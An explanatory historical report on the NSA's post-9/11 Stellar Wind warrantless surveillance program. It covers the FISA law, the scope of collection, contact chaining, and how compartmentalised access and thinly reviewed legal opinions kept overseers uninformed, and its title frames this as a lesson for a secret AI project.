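# Stellar Wind: how post-9/11 warrantless surveillance was hidden from its overseers, and what this implies for a secret AI project

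## The surveillance law and the overseers in place in 2001

Stellar Wind was the code name of a surveillance program that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, ran from October 2001 to January 2007. President George W. Bush started it on October 4, 2001, a little over three weeks after the September 11 attacks, by signing a secret order called a presidential authorization, which he renewed every 30 to 60 days. Congress later directed the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice and Defense Departments and three intelligence bodies to review the program, and they counted 43 authorizations (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). Official reports such as theirs call it the President's Surveillance Program.

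Under Stellar Wind, the NSA collected both the content of communications, meaning what people said or wrote, and metadata, the record of the contact. For a phone call, metadata includes the two numbers and the date, time and duration. Some of this collection took place inside the United States, where a 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), appeared to require a court order. The program had no court order until July 2004, and most of the people responsible for overseeing such surveillance did not know the program existed. How this happened matters for any secret government project of comparable importance, including one to develop advanced AI. The explanation starts with the rules in force in 2001 and the information each overseer needed before it could act.

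### SHAMROCK, MINARET and the Church Committee

FISA grew out of an earlier NSA scandal. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho investigated the intelligence agencies. Its discoveries included two NSA programs, SHAMROCK and MINARET, that the public had never heard of, according to the Senate's history of the inquiry.

SHAMROCK was the older and larger program. From August 1945 to May 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its military predecessors copies of international telegrams. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* estimated that analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the program's last years. The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part, and the executives agreed only on the condition that the Attorney General would protect them.

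In 1948 the office of the Secretary of Defense tried to make the arrangement legal by amending the Communications Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and the Secretary's representative then told the chairman that the department did not want it debated on the Senate floor. The bill apparently went no further, and the collection continued for another 27 years. The Church Committee (1975) heard in public session that, by the end, only three people at the NSA had substantial knowledge of the collection. One of them, the former deputy director Louis Tordella, believed that no president since Truman had known about it.

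MINARET was an NSA watch list. From 1967, the FBI, the Secret Service and other agencies gave the NSA the names of Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements, and the NSA picked out their messages from the international traffic it was already intercepting. About 1,200 American names were added over six years. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the people on the list.

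An explicit aim of MINARET's 1969 charter was to restrict knowledge that the NSA was collecting such material. The program's reports carried no serial number and did not mention the agency. Most of the messages were personal and harmless, and the committee concluded that the reason for the extra secrecy was that the targets were Americans. Lew Allen, the NSA director who shut the program down in 1973, complained that the controls were so tight that the intelligence lost much of its value.

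Little law governed this surveillance. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Keith* case that the president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but it left open whether he needs one for foreign powers and their agents. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA in October 1973 that the watch lists were of questionable legality, and the NSA dropped them. This was an administrative choice, since no statute forbade the lists, and the committee warned that the agency could start again whenever the executive branch gave the order.

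Congress responded by setting up a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber, the Senate's in 1976 and the House's in 1977, and by passing FISA in October 1978.

### What FISA required

In *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, Kris (2007), a former Justice Department lawyer, marks every amendment made after September 11, so readers can still see the Act as it stood when the program began. The Act's central rule required a court order for "electronic surveillance", which it defined to include any interception, inside the United States, of the contents of a wire communication to or from a person in the country, unless one of the parties consented. Tapping a cable in New Jersey to hear a suspect in Pakistan call someone in New York therefore needed a court order, even if the NSA was interested only in the suspect. Most interception abroad fell outside the Act, and the NSA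 conducted it under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential directive.

To get an order, a federal officer applied under oath to a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), with the Attorney General's personal approval. The application described the target, the facts behind the suspicion, the means of surveillance and the "minimization procedures", the rules limiting what the government kept and passed on about Americans. A senior official had to certify that the government wanted foreign intelligence and could not reasonably get it by normal investigation.

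The judge then had to find probable cause (a reasonable belief based on facts) that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that the target was using or about to use each phone line or other facility named. Groups engaged in international terrorism counted as foreign powers, so the Act covered al-Qaeda from the start. A judge could not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech or protest protected by the First Amendment, which would have ruled out much of MINARET. Orders against individuals generally ran for up to 90 days.

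FISA's treatment of metadata was less obvious. The Act defined "contents" much more broadly than ordinary usage does, to include the identity of the parties and the existence of a communication. A separate part of the Act allowed the use of devices that record dialing information, also under court order. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director in 2001, told the White House that metadata had weaker constitutional protection than content. He later told the inspectors general that he had also informed the White House that the NSA needed a court order to collect either one from a wire in the United States if one end of the communication was in the country.

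The Act had two provisions for urgent cases. Under one, the Attorney General could start surveillance at once in an emergency if he determined that the factual basis for a court order existed, told a judge at the time and applied for the order within 24 hours. If the judge refused, the surveillance had to stop and the government could make almost no use of what it had gathered. Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2002* (2001), which became law on December 28, 2001. The 72-hour rule did not exist when Bush signed the first authorization, though accounts of why the NSA found FISA too slow often mention it, as the inspectors general's does. Hayden's objection would have applied under either deadline, because the Attorney General still had to satisfy himself before surveillance began that the case would meet the court's standard.

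The other provision let the president order surveillance without the court's approval for fifteen calendar days after Congress declared war. Congress did not declare war in 2001, but it passed an authorization to use military force. Bush's orders cited that authorization and the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution as their legal basis.

In 1978 Congress tried to settle whether a president had to use FISA at all. It added a sentence to the criminal code that made FISA and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance, and it repealed a 1968 clause that had disclaimed any intent to limit the president's power to gather foreign intelligence. Congress also made it a crime for officials to intentionally conduct surveillance without authority from a statute, with a penalty of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Victims who learned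 of the surveillance could sue for damages.

John Yoo, the Justice Department lawyer who wrote the first legal opinions on Stellar Wind, argued in November 2001 that FISA could not constitutionally bind the president in this way, and that Congress had never clearly said it meant to restrict warrantless searches for national security. The Supreme Court had never decided the constitutional question. His claim about Congress is hard to reconcile with the exclusivity sentence and the prison term.

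Congress was also willing to change the Act. Days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president order foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order. The NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House on September 20 to ask whether the idea had merit, and the inspectors general found no record of a reply. In October the USA PATRIOT Act loosened FISA in other ways. Foreign intelligence now had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance rather than "the purpose", and the court grew from seven judges to eleven. Most of these changes were to expire at the end of 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

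### The overseers and what they needed to know

The Chief Justice chose the judges of the FISA Court from among sitting federal district judges, for terms of up to seven years. A judge could grant, change or refuse an order, demand more information, and check afterwards whether the government had followed the minimization procedures. The judge heard only the government's side and had nothing to rule on unless the government applied for an order.

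The intelligence committees could hold hearings, demand documents, rewrite the law and cut off money. FISA required the Attorney General to "fully inform" them twice a year, but only about surveillance under FISA, so a program outside it would not appear in those reports. The National Security Act of 1947, as later amended, imposed a wider duty on the executive branch to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and to report illegal activities promptly. The Act qualified this duty by telling officials to inform the committees with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

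The statute allowed narrower notice for covert action, which it defined as secret activity meant to influence conditions abroad. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight": the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. The definition excluded activities whose main purpose was to acquire intelligence. On its face, the statute therefore called for notifying the full committees of a surveillance program, and anyone who wanted to tell fewer people had to rely on the "due regard" phrase.

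Inside the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote legal opinions that other agencies normally treat as binding. It answered questions from the White House and other agencies, relying on the facts they supplied, but they did not have to consult it. No law required Bush to get Justice Department approval for the authorizations, although he got it for the first one.

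Agency lawyers had less formal power, but they were closer to the work. In January 1973 the CIA's general counsel warned that listening to calls between the United States and South America for a drug watch list might break the law, and the CIA stopped. The NSA, which had no statutory charter to limit it, continued until June. By 2001 the NSA's lawyers could cite FISA. When Hayden approved new collection on September 14, they attached a handwritten note warning that the NSA could not do contact chaining on a US number without a court order. Contact chaining means using metadata to trace a number's contacts and then their contacts.

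That note bears on a disagreement about how much the reforms of the 1970s changed the NSA. Dave Owen, an Army signals intelligence officer, wrote in 2012 that they had made its culture strongly averse to collecting intelligence on Americans. After the disclosures of 2013, Aftergood (2013), in *NSA Surveillance and the Failure of Intelligence Oversight*, called that claim disingenuous or uninformed. Owen seems to have had a point about at least the lawyers in September 2001, but they could warn only about plans they saw.

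Inspectors general at the Justice Department, the Defense Department and the CIA could open investigations, demand documents and report to Congress. The head of the department or agency could block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress then had to be told. The NSA's own inspector general was in a weaker position because the agency's director filled the post. Employees could also report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who would forward it to the intelligence committees, but they had to know enough about a program to be concerned.

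The last overseer was the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small panel of outside advisers to the president. Agencies' general counsels and inspectors general had to report to it, at least quarterly, any activity they had reason to believe was unlawful. The board passed serious cases to the president and the Attorney General, who had both signed the first Stellar Wind authorization.

### Compartments and reading in

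A security clearance gives a person access up to a level of secrecy, such as Top Secret. A compartment further restricts information on one subject to a list of approved people, so a high clearance alone is not enough to see it. Officials formally give a person access, or "read in" that person, by briefing them on the secret and their duty to protect it and adding their name to the list. People who are not read in may not even learn that the secret exists, whatever their rank or legal responsibilities.

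Compartments serve a sound purpose. A secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it, and interception stops being useful once the target finds out. But every power described above depends on information, and whoever controls the access list decides which overseers get it. An inspector general or committee chair outside the compartment does not know which documents to demand. MINARET had already shown that officials could use compartments to hide an activity from their own colleagues.

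### Timeline, 2001 to 2008

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 4, 2001 | Bush signs the first presidential authorization, and Attorney General John Ashcroft certifies it the same day. |
| November 2, 2001 | Bush signs the second authorization; Yoo completes the first legal opinion directly on the program. |
| December 28, 2001 | FISA's emergency period goes from 24 to 72 hours. |
| May 2003 | Yoo leaves the Justice Department. |
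| March 2004 | The White House renews the program without the Justice Department's agreement. |
| July 2004 | The FISA Court issues its first order for part of the program, the collection of Internet metadata. |
| December 16–17, 2005 | *The New York Times* reports the warrantless interception, and Bush confirms it the next day in a radio address. |
| May 2006 | The FISA Court approves the collection of telephone metadata. |
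| December 8, 2006 | Bush signs the last of the 43 authorizations. |
| January 2007 | Content collection moves to FISA Court orders, and collection under presidential authorization ends. |
| August 2007 | Congress passes the Protect America Act, a temporary law on surveillance of people abroad. |
| July 10, 2008 | Bush signs the FISA Amendments Act, which also orders the inspectors general to review the program. |

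## What the program collected and how its scope changed

Stellar Wind collected the content of telephone calls, the content of internet communications (mainly email), telephone metadata and internet metadata. To collect content, the NSA targeted particular phone numbers and email addresses. It collected metadata in bulk, taking the records of everyone who used a given network or cable and searching them later. The two methods affected very different numbers of people, so a figure for one can't be used to estimate the other.

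The fullest account comes from the NSA's inspector general, who wrote the agency's part of the 2009 joint review. The government released the final version in 2015, with many figures blacked out, in a volume that opens with the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Review of the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). An earlier version, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), supplies many of the missing numbers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the draft, and The Guardian published it in June 2013, as the journalist Julian Sanchez recounted.

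### The companies

The NSA needed the private companies that owned the cables and switches. According to the NSA, about 20 percent of the world's international calling minutes in 2003 began or ended in the United States, and another 13 percent passed through it on the way between other countries. International internet capacity was even more concentrated in the United States, and in 2002 less than 1 percent of it ran between regions that did not include the country.

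Three companies, which the draft identifies only as A, B and C, could give the NSA access to about 81 percent of the calls into and out of the country. The agency did not approach local telephone companies, which would have supplied mainly domestic calls. Access to the cables also let the NSA collect more communications between foreigners abroad, which Hayden called "the real gold of the Program."

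| Stream | What the NSA received | Main suppliers | Numbers or addresses targeted, 2001–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone content | Calls to and from targeted numbers | A, B and C from October 2001 | 15,646 foreign, 2,612 in the US |
| Internet content | Email of targeted addresses | A from October 2001, B from early 2002, C from April 2005 | 19,000 foreign, 406 in the US |
| Telephone metadata | Records of all calls on long-distance and international networks | A from November 2001, B from February 2002 | None: bulk collection, volume redacted |
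| Internet metadata | Sender and recipient addresses, but not subject lines, from selected data links | A and B from late 2001, C from April 2005 | None: bulk collection, volume redacted |

The telephone metadata came from records that the companies already kept for billing. Cleared employees at companies A and B bundled the records into large files and sent them to the NSA hourly or daily. Since the files covered the companies' whole long-distance networks, they included calls between Americans in different parts of the country. For internet metadata, the NSA chose links that carried mostly foreign traffic. It stopped collecting internet metadata from March to July 2004 after a dispute over whether the collection was legal.

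Companies A and B had offered help before the program existed. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calling records around September 11 and offered the records to the NSA, which had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company contact the FBI. After Bush signed the authorization, NSA staff asked companies A, B and C to take part and told them participation was voluntary. All three agreed within days, and none officially knew about the others. The draft's dates conflict, putting the first approach on October 8 but the first telephone content from A and B on October 6. The companies already supplied calls to the NSA under other authorities, so collection may have begun before anyone formally asked.

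Starting October 16, Hayden sent the companies letters saying that the president had authorized the request and the Attorney General had concurred. The NSA sent new letters each time the president renewed the program, for a total of 147 by December 2006.

The NSA had less success elsewhere:

- Company D, an internet provider, supplied a small amount of email between April and November 2003.
- Company E's chief executive agreed to help after the NSA asked for call records to protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its general counsel eventually refused.
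- Company F asked for a letter from the Attorney General and stayed out because of its potential liability.
- Company G's general counsel wanted advice from an outside lawyer, and the NSA gave up on the company because it thought the extra disclosure was too risky.

Even company C, which had taken part from the start, asked in June 2003 for a written opinion from the Attorney General and an instruction to comply. In August he sent a letter directing it to comply. The companies could refuse, and their lawyers asked some of the questions an overseer would have asked. But a company that wanted independent legal advice had to bring in another outsider, and G's request for such advice ended the discussion.

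### From a foreign number to an FBI lead

Suppose the CIA gives the NSA a phone number in Pakistan that a suspected al-Qaeda member uses. The NSA can target the number's calls, search the metadata for its contacts, or both.

To target a phone number's calls, an NSA analyst decided whether the number met the terms of the presidential authorization. Foreign numbers needed no further approval. A collection manager sent the number to the companies, which set their equipment to pick out its calls. For an email address, the NSA sent the instruction directly to equipment installed on the companies' premises. One room containing such equipment, Room 641A in an AT&T building in San Francisco, later became public knowledge. The collected calls and emails went into restricted sections of the NSA's databases.

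Requests to search for contacts went to the Metadata Analysis Center, a round-the-clock office that the NSA set up for the program with an initial staff of 20. A shift coordinator there checked whether the request showed a link to terrorism, and could approve it, limit it to direct contacts or turn it down. In a 2005 memo, quoted in the final version in the Department of Defense Inspector General's volume, NSA lawyers explained how strong the link had to be. Analysts needed facts, which could come from a newspaper article. Another agency's bare statement that someone belonged to al-Qaeda was not enough, but the facts did not have to show that the person was more likely than not a member.

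If the search finds that the Pakistani number has called a number in Ohio, the analyst has to submit a written justification, supporting evidence and a checklist before listening to the Ohio number's calls. The chief of the NSA's counterterrorism unit, or a stand-in, then approves or rejects the request. This was a real internal check, but everyone involved worked for the NSA, and under FISA a judge would have made the decision.

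The analyst also wrote a short report called a "tipper", which went to both the FBI and the CIA regardless of which agency had asked. It listed the numbers of interest and left out the rest of the network the search had found. The NSA sent the earliest tippers by encrypted email without identifying their source, a method its staff called "hidden in plain sight." When the FBI and the CIA wanted to know how the NSA had learned certain things, the NSA switched to "tear line" reports, which contained the full intelligence for readers with the right clearance and a cleaned-up version that concealed the interception.

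The FBI then disguised the lead further. According to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, a headquarters unit rewrote the tippers as Secret-level reports outside the Stellar Wind compartment and sent them to field offices. The field offices could use the information "for lead purposes only" and not in court proceedings. In the example, an agent in Ohio would learn that the local number was connected to a terrorism suspect, but not that the NSA had found the connection without a court order.

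Agents had to act on some of these leads by identifying the subscriber and looking for links to terrorism. Some complained of too little guidance and doubted whether a lead was enough to justify opening a national security investigation. In 2003 FBI headquarters took over sending national security letters, written demands for subscriber records that do not need a judge's approval. New guidelines also let agents conduct a "threat assessment", which could include database searches and an interview, before opening an investigation.

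The results generally went into FBI databases whether or not the agents found a link to terrorism. An innocent subscriber in Ohio could therefore end up with an FBI record because of a call from Pakistan. The NSA knew little about what the FBI or the CIA did with its reports. The agents did not know where a lead came from, so they could not easily judge how strong it was.

### How contact chaining reaches so many people

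Contact chaining starts from one number, the seed. The people in direct contact with the seed are one "hop" away, and their contacts are two hops away. If everyone has 100 contacts, the search reaches 100 people at one hop, 10,000 at two and 1,000,000 at three.

These figures assume that no two people share a contact, but many do. If half of each person's contacts have already appeared in the search, everyone after the seed adds only 50 new people, and the search reaches 5,000 people at two hops and 250,000 at three. Each hop after the first still multiplies the total by 50. A busy number, such as an airline's booking line, raises the total because it connects thousands of strangers.

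A rule about the seed therefore does little to limit how many people a search reaches. The NSA's lawyers required evidence linking the seed to terrorism, but not about the 10,000 people two hops away. A stricter test that halves the number of seeds roughly halves the number of people reached, while adding one hop multiplies that number by up to 100.

NSA analysts usually stopped at two hops because they found longer chains unhelpful, although the authorizations did not forbid going further. The NSA also built an automated system that compared incoming metadata with numbers the agency had already approved and alerted analysts to new direct contacts with those numbers.

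Before Stellar Wind, the NSA could follow a chain of contacts to an American number but not through it to that number's own contacts. In 1999, amid fears of attacks around the millennium, the agency proposed chaining through American numbers while hiding the digits from its own analysts. The Justice Department office that handled FISA applications rejected the plan that December, saying it would be electronic surveillance under FISA. Less than two years later, the presidential authorization allowed chaining through American numbers without a court order.

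The NSA defended bulk collection by saying that analysts looked at very little of the data. In an August 2006 application to the FISA Court for permission to continue the telephone collection, it estimated that analysts would see one in every four million of the telephone records it stored. The NSA's inspector general noted that this estimate could not be replicated. The total and daily numbers of records remain redacted, so nobody outside the government can calculate how many records analysts would see. The number of people would be even harder to calculate, because one person generates many records.

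### The size of the program

Between October 2001 and January 2007, the NSA targeted the content of about 37,664 phone numbers and email addresses, about 8 percent of them in the United States. *Edward Snowden and the STELLARWIND report* (2020), an analysis on the signals intelligence blog Electrospaces, gives the breakdown in the table above, including a total of 3,018 American numbers and addresses. The program's own management office supplied the figures, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General did not independently verify them.

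The number of people whose words the NSA recorded is unknown, because one target may have used several phone numbers and every interception also captured whoever was at the other end of the call. "In the United States" refers to the target's location, not citizenship.

The total also covers more than five years, and fewer targets were under surveillance at any one time. Near its end, the program was collecting from about 11,000 foreign numbers and addresses. In August 2007 Mike McConnell, then the director of national intelligence, told the El Paso Times that targets on "the U.S. persons side" numbered 100 or fewer. This fits a total of 3,018 if he meant people under surveillance at one time.

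In 2006 the NSA's inspector general checked a random sample of the American targets and found that every one met the program's criteria. He concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of the American targets had links to al-Qaeda, its associates or other international terrorist threats. The result is good evidence that NSA staff followed the rules for choosing targets, but weaker evidence that the targets were terrorists, since the NSA's standard did not require even a 50 percent chance that they were. A 2005 review had found clerical errors, including numbers that stayed under surveillance after analysts had dropped them and numbers that staff had added by mistyping.

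The blog Electrospaces takes these figures as evidence that the NSA did not monitor millions of Americans, and criticizes Snowden for leaving them out of his memoir, which calls bulk collection mass surveillance. The figures support the blog's point about the content of communications. On metadata, the disagreement is largely about whether surveillance begins when an agency stores a person's records or only when an analyst looks at them. Either way, the NSA held calling records for a large share of the country's long-distance users.

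The program was cheap for its reach. The NSA spent about $146 million on it from fiscal year 2002 through 2006, excluding staff pay. It spent about 70 percent of that acquiring metadata and content, including the initial setup. About 90 NSA employees had access within the first week, and over the program's life the NSA cleared 3,033 people, of whom 1,936 worked at the agency. The later totals count everyone who ever had access, so fewer people worked on the program at any one time.

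### What the authorizations allowed

The authorization of October 4, 2001 permitted more than the NSA's director realized. It let the NSA intercept a communication if there was probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan, or was engaged in or preparing for international terrorism. An aid worker's call home from Kabul would have qualified under the Afghanistan clause, even if nobody suspected the worker of anything. NSA employees, not a judge, decided whether there was probable cause.

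The first authorization also covered communications entirely within the United States. Hayden told the inspectors general that he did not realize this until David Addington, the vice president's counsel, who wrote the order, raised it at a meeting about renewing the program. Hayden said he replied that the NSA would not collect domestic calls because it was a foreign intelligence agency, its systems were not built for domestic collection, and he would demand such strong evidence that the government might as well go to the FISA Court. Hayden's own decision kept the NSA from deliberately collecting purely domestic calls until the authorization's wording changed.

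The first authorization allowed metadata collection only if at least one party was outside the United States or no party was known to be a US citizen. The citizenship condition was easy to meet because phone records do not include the user's nationality. Under this wording alone, a call between two unidentified people in Ohio could qualify.

The inspectors general discuss the second authorization, of November 2, 2001, among the early revisions, but the changes remain redacted. The final NSA report describes the earliest changes only in general terms. One ruled out reading the authorization to allow the NSA to collect communications with both ends in the United States. The other added a "qualification" that the NSA could collect metadata for communications related to international terrorism.

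This change may have loosened the rule, though it sounds like a tightening. In its account of contact chaining, the same report lists the link to terrorism as an alternative to the conditions on location and citizenship, so meeting any one of them was enough. If the early change worked this way, the metadata rules now covered calls between two known citizens inside the country, provided that specific facts tied the call to terrorism. The NSA's lawyers were stricter than the order and required a terrorism link for every chain.

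The NSA reported three early cases in which analysts violated the rules for using metadata. In the first, the target was foreign but had no link to terrorism. In the second, analysts traced the contacts of an American phone number that the FBI had provided, in a case that involved a terrorist threat inside the United States but no known international link. The third involved international terrorism but no threat of an attack in the United States.

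The list of permitted targets also changed with events abroad. In January 2002, after the Taliban lost power, the authorizations stopped naming Afghanistan. On March 28, 2003, days after the invasion of Iraq, CIA director George Tenet determined that the Iraqi Intelligence Service was engaged in terrorist activities and threatened US interests. Bush had started the program in response to al-Qaeda, but he agreed that the NSA could also use it against the Iraqi service, which FISA already allowed the NSA to target with a court order. The NSA did so until March 2004, after which the program focused on al-Qaeda and its affiliates.

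Domestic collection was banned, but NSA managers told the inspectors general that they had no readily available technical way to guarantee that they would never pick up a domestic call. The agency reported incidents in which it unintentionally collected domestic calls or communications it had not targeted. Its inspector general found that staff had followed the procedures in these cases by reporting the mistake, correcting the collection and deleting the records. The number of incidents remains redacted.

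Deleting the records protected the people whose calls the NSA had collected by mistake, but it could also make the mistake harder to investigate. In 2004, the NSA deleted all the records related to one incident, so its inspector general could no longer determine exactly what the agency had collected or how much. The released text does not describe the incident.

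## How secret legal opinions and a short access list replaced review

Stellar Wind had a form of review built in. The president's order expired every 30 to 60 days, and each renewal normally passed through the CIA, the Defense Department and the Justice Department before it reached him. Lawyers at those agencies could have caught the program's legal and factual problems early, but for almost two years they did not, largely because the White House decided who could know about the program and who could read the legal opinions that justified it.

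### One day in October 2001

In late September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney asked Tenet, the CIA director, whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden replied that it could do nothing more under its existing authority, then explained what it could do with more. After two more meetings, Cheney told Hayden to work out a solution with Addington.

Hayden told the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI that he was the only NSA official who helped Addington write the order. The NSA's general counsel had no part in the drafting, and Hayden said nobody from the Justice Department joined his discussions with Addington. The participants did not document these early discussions, so the NSA Office of the Inspector General had no record of who attended the White House meetings or what they discussed.

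Most of the approvals came on October 4. Tenet signed a memorandum on the terrorist threat. Attorney General John Ashcroft learned of the program, according to NSA records, and certified it as lawful the same day. Bush signed the order. Hayden told the NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, about the program and asked whether it was legal. Deitz said the next day that he believed it was. Two more NSA lawyers agreed on October 11, five days after collection had begun. The general counsel's office did not formally record its reasoning.

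The Justice Department had not yet written an opinion on the program either. Yoo, a deputy in its Office of Legal Counsel, had written about a hypothetical surveillance program in a memorandum dated September 17, and he prepared a longer version dated October 4 for Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel. He did not write an opinion on the actual program until November 2, which was 29 days after Ashcroft had certified it.

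Hayden said he took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the White House and the Justice Department had reviewed the program. He told his staff that the NSA's general counsel had found it legal. Each approval made the next person more confident, although the Justice Department had not yet written its legal analysis of the program.

### The renewal cycle

Each renewal began with a memorandum on the current threat from al-Qaeda and its affiliates. CIA terrorism analysts wrote it until May 2003, using all the intelligence available to them. At first the analysts had no access to Stellar Wind and did not know what the memorandum was for.

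John Moseman, Tenet's chief of staff, then added a paragraph at the end. The president received it under the CIA director's signature, but Moseman recalled that either Gonzales, the president's own lawyer, or Addington, the vice president's, had originally given him the text. It stated that the groups described in the memorandum were able and willing to attack the United States again. It recommended that the president let the secretary of defense use the NSA and other military capabilities to collect intelligence inside the country, and described what they would collect and under what conditions.

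CIA lawyers checked the draft before Tenet signed it. John Rizzo, the agency's acting general counsel, said that the drafts were generally sufficient, but that some contained too little threat information or did not make a compelling case for renewal. He asked the analysts to revise those drafts or add other information they had. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone treated a weak draft as a reason to let the program lapse.

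Tenet and the secretary of defense signed the finished memorandum. No CIA director or acting director ever refused to sign one. In May 2003 the drafting moved to a new interagency center, later called the National Counterterrorism Center. Staff who worked on the later memoranda understood that if they identified a threat, the president would probably renew the program. They called the documents the "scary memos", according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a shorter public version of the joint review by the inspectors general of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI.

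The nickname does not show that the analysts exaggerated. The inspector general for the director of national intelligence found the later drafting process reasonable, and analysts called the evidence of an al-Qaeda threat overwhelming. The problem was that the memoranda mainly addressed whether al-Qaeda was dangerous, which few officials doubted. Steven Bradbury, who later led the Office of Legal Counsel, said the main reason for renewing the order so often was to review the program's value and effectiveness. Yet the CIA's memoranda did not assess whether the program had helped with the threats reported in earlier memoranda.

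The Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the memorandum next. It considered whether the threat was still serious enough to make warrantless surveillance "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. It then advised the Attorney General whether he could certify the order "as to form and legality", the same phrase the office uses when it reviews executive orders. Until May 2003, Yoo was the only person in the office who could do this work.

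The certification was optional, but Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer who later reviewed the program, thought one purpose was to give the program a sense of legitimacy. Gonzales said the certification would reassure the NSA, which was doing something it had not done before, and the companies that were helping. He added that the signature would be valuable "for purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. The certification was therefore partly for people who would never see the legal opinion behind it and would assume the department had examined the program in the usual way.

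The White House attached the memorandum to the order, which Bush then signed. Each order declared that an extraordinary emergency still existed and required officials to keep the program secret. Addington usually delivered the order to the NSA himself.

### Yoo's opinion of November 2, 2001

Yoo warned at the start that the opinion had not gone through his office's usual editing and review, because the subject was sensitive and time was short. He acknowledged that Bush's order was "in tension with FISA" and could look like a violation subject to the Act's civil and criminal penalties. He argued, for several reasons, that the program was lawful anyway.

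Yoo mainly argued that the Constitution makes the president responsible for defending the country and that Congress cannot limit his power to gather the intelligence he needs to do so. He described FISA as a "safe harbor", meaning that a president who followed it could be sure his surveillance was lawful but could also act outside it. If FISA did prohibit surveillance outside its procedures, Yoo wrote, that prohibition was unconstitutional.

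Yoo also offered a reading of FISA that avoided striking down any part of it. When one reading of a law would raise serious constitutional doubts, courts often choose another plausible reading, a practice called constitutional avoidance. Yoo claimed that Congress had never clearly restricted warrantless searches for national security, which let him read FISA as leaving the president's power alone.

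With FISA out of the way, the program only had to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Yoo argued that it did, for four reasons:

- The amendment raised no concern when the NSA intercepted foreigners outside the United States.
- The government may search people crossing the border without a warrant, and a call into or out of the country crosses it too.
- Surveillance in direct support of military operations did not trigger the amendment's protections, in part because its main purpose was to prevent abuses by law enforcement.
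- The Supreme Court had allowed some searches without a warrant when the government had a special need, such as drug tests for employees and checkpoints for drunk drivers, and no need was greater than national security.

The last two arguments fit the program poorly. Stellar Wind sent many of its leads to the FBI, which is a law enforcement agency. Drivers stopped at a checkpoint know they have been stopped and can challenge the stop in court, while the people whose calls the NSA intercepted did not know it was listening.

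In October 2002, Yoo wrote another opinion at Ashcroft's request, with the same basic analysis. The program had been running for a year, and still no other lawyer in his office had checked his work.

### What Yoo's successors found

Philbin took over as Ashcroft's adviser on the program after Yoo left in May 2003. When he read Yoo's opinions, he noticed that they did not mention FISA's 15-day exception for declared wars. That provision makes it hard to argue that Congress never meant to limit wartime surveillance, because it sets a limit for wartime. Yoo could have argued that the provision was unconstitutional or did not apply to an undeclared war.

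Yoo also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the best-known Supreme Court case on a president acting against the wishes of Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. Jackson's analysis became important when the Office of Legal Counsel reconsidered Yoo's opinions.

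A lawyer could argue that *Youngstown* was about seizing private property inside the country to keep factories running, and that intercepting an enemy's communications is much closer to the president's military role. But a legal opinion is supposed to identify the strongest authority against its conclusion and explain why that authority should not prevail, and the opinion Ashcroft and Gonzales were relying on did neither.

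The Justice Department eventually gave up Yoo's reading of FISA. In January 2009, Bradbury wrote about a separate Yoo opinion, from February 2002, that made the same claim that Congress had not clearly restricted the president. He called the claim "problematic and questionable" and "not supported by convincing reasoning".

Yoo also got some of the facts wrong. His November opinion dealt almost entirely with the interception of calls and emails, the part of the program that Bush later acknowledged. He also discussed the program's other activities, but described the scope of some of them inaccurately. The government has redacted the details. These errors mattered because an opinion can approve only the activity it describes, and they became a serious obstacle to certifying the program in 2004.

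These defects did not prove that the whole program was illegal. In August 2003, Philbin told Ashcroft that the legal analysis had problems but its conclusions were probably sound. Philbin set out to write a replacement and advised Ashcroft to keep certifying the program in the meantime. The department later defended much of the program on a different theory, based on Congress's authorization to use military force.

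Yoo either declined or did not respond to the inspectors general's request for an interview, so they could not ask him about the omissions. They quote his book, *War by Other Means*, in which he wrote that he was an appointee who shared the administration's "general constitutional philosophy" and that the office had hired him specifically to supervise its work on foreign affairs and national security. This explains why he handled the subject, but not why he did so without his superior's knowledge.

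That superior was Jay Bybee, who led the Office of Legal Counsel from November 2001 to March 2003. Bybee praised Yoo as "articulate and brilliant" but said he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed" to learn from the media that Yoo had written opinions on the program. He said that deputies often advised the White House directly, but that the head of the office had to know about every opinion it issued. Other senior officials told the inspectors general that the office normally put its opinions through rigorous peer review. Neither Bybee nor Gonzales could say how Yoo had come to be responsible for the program.

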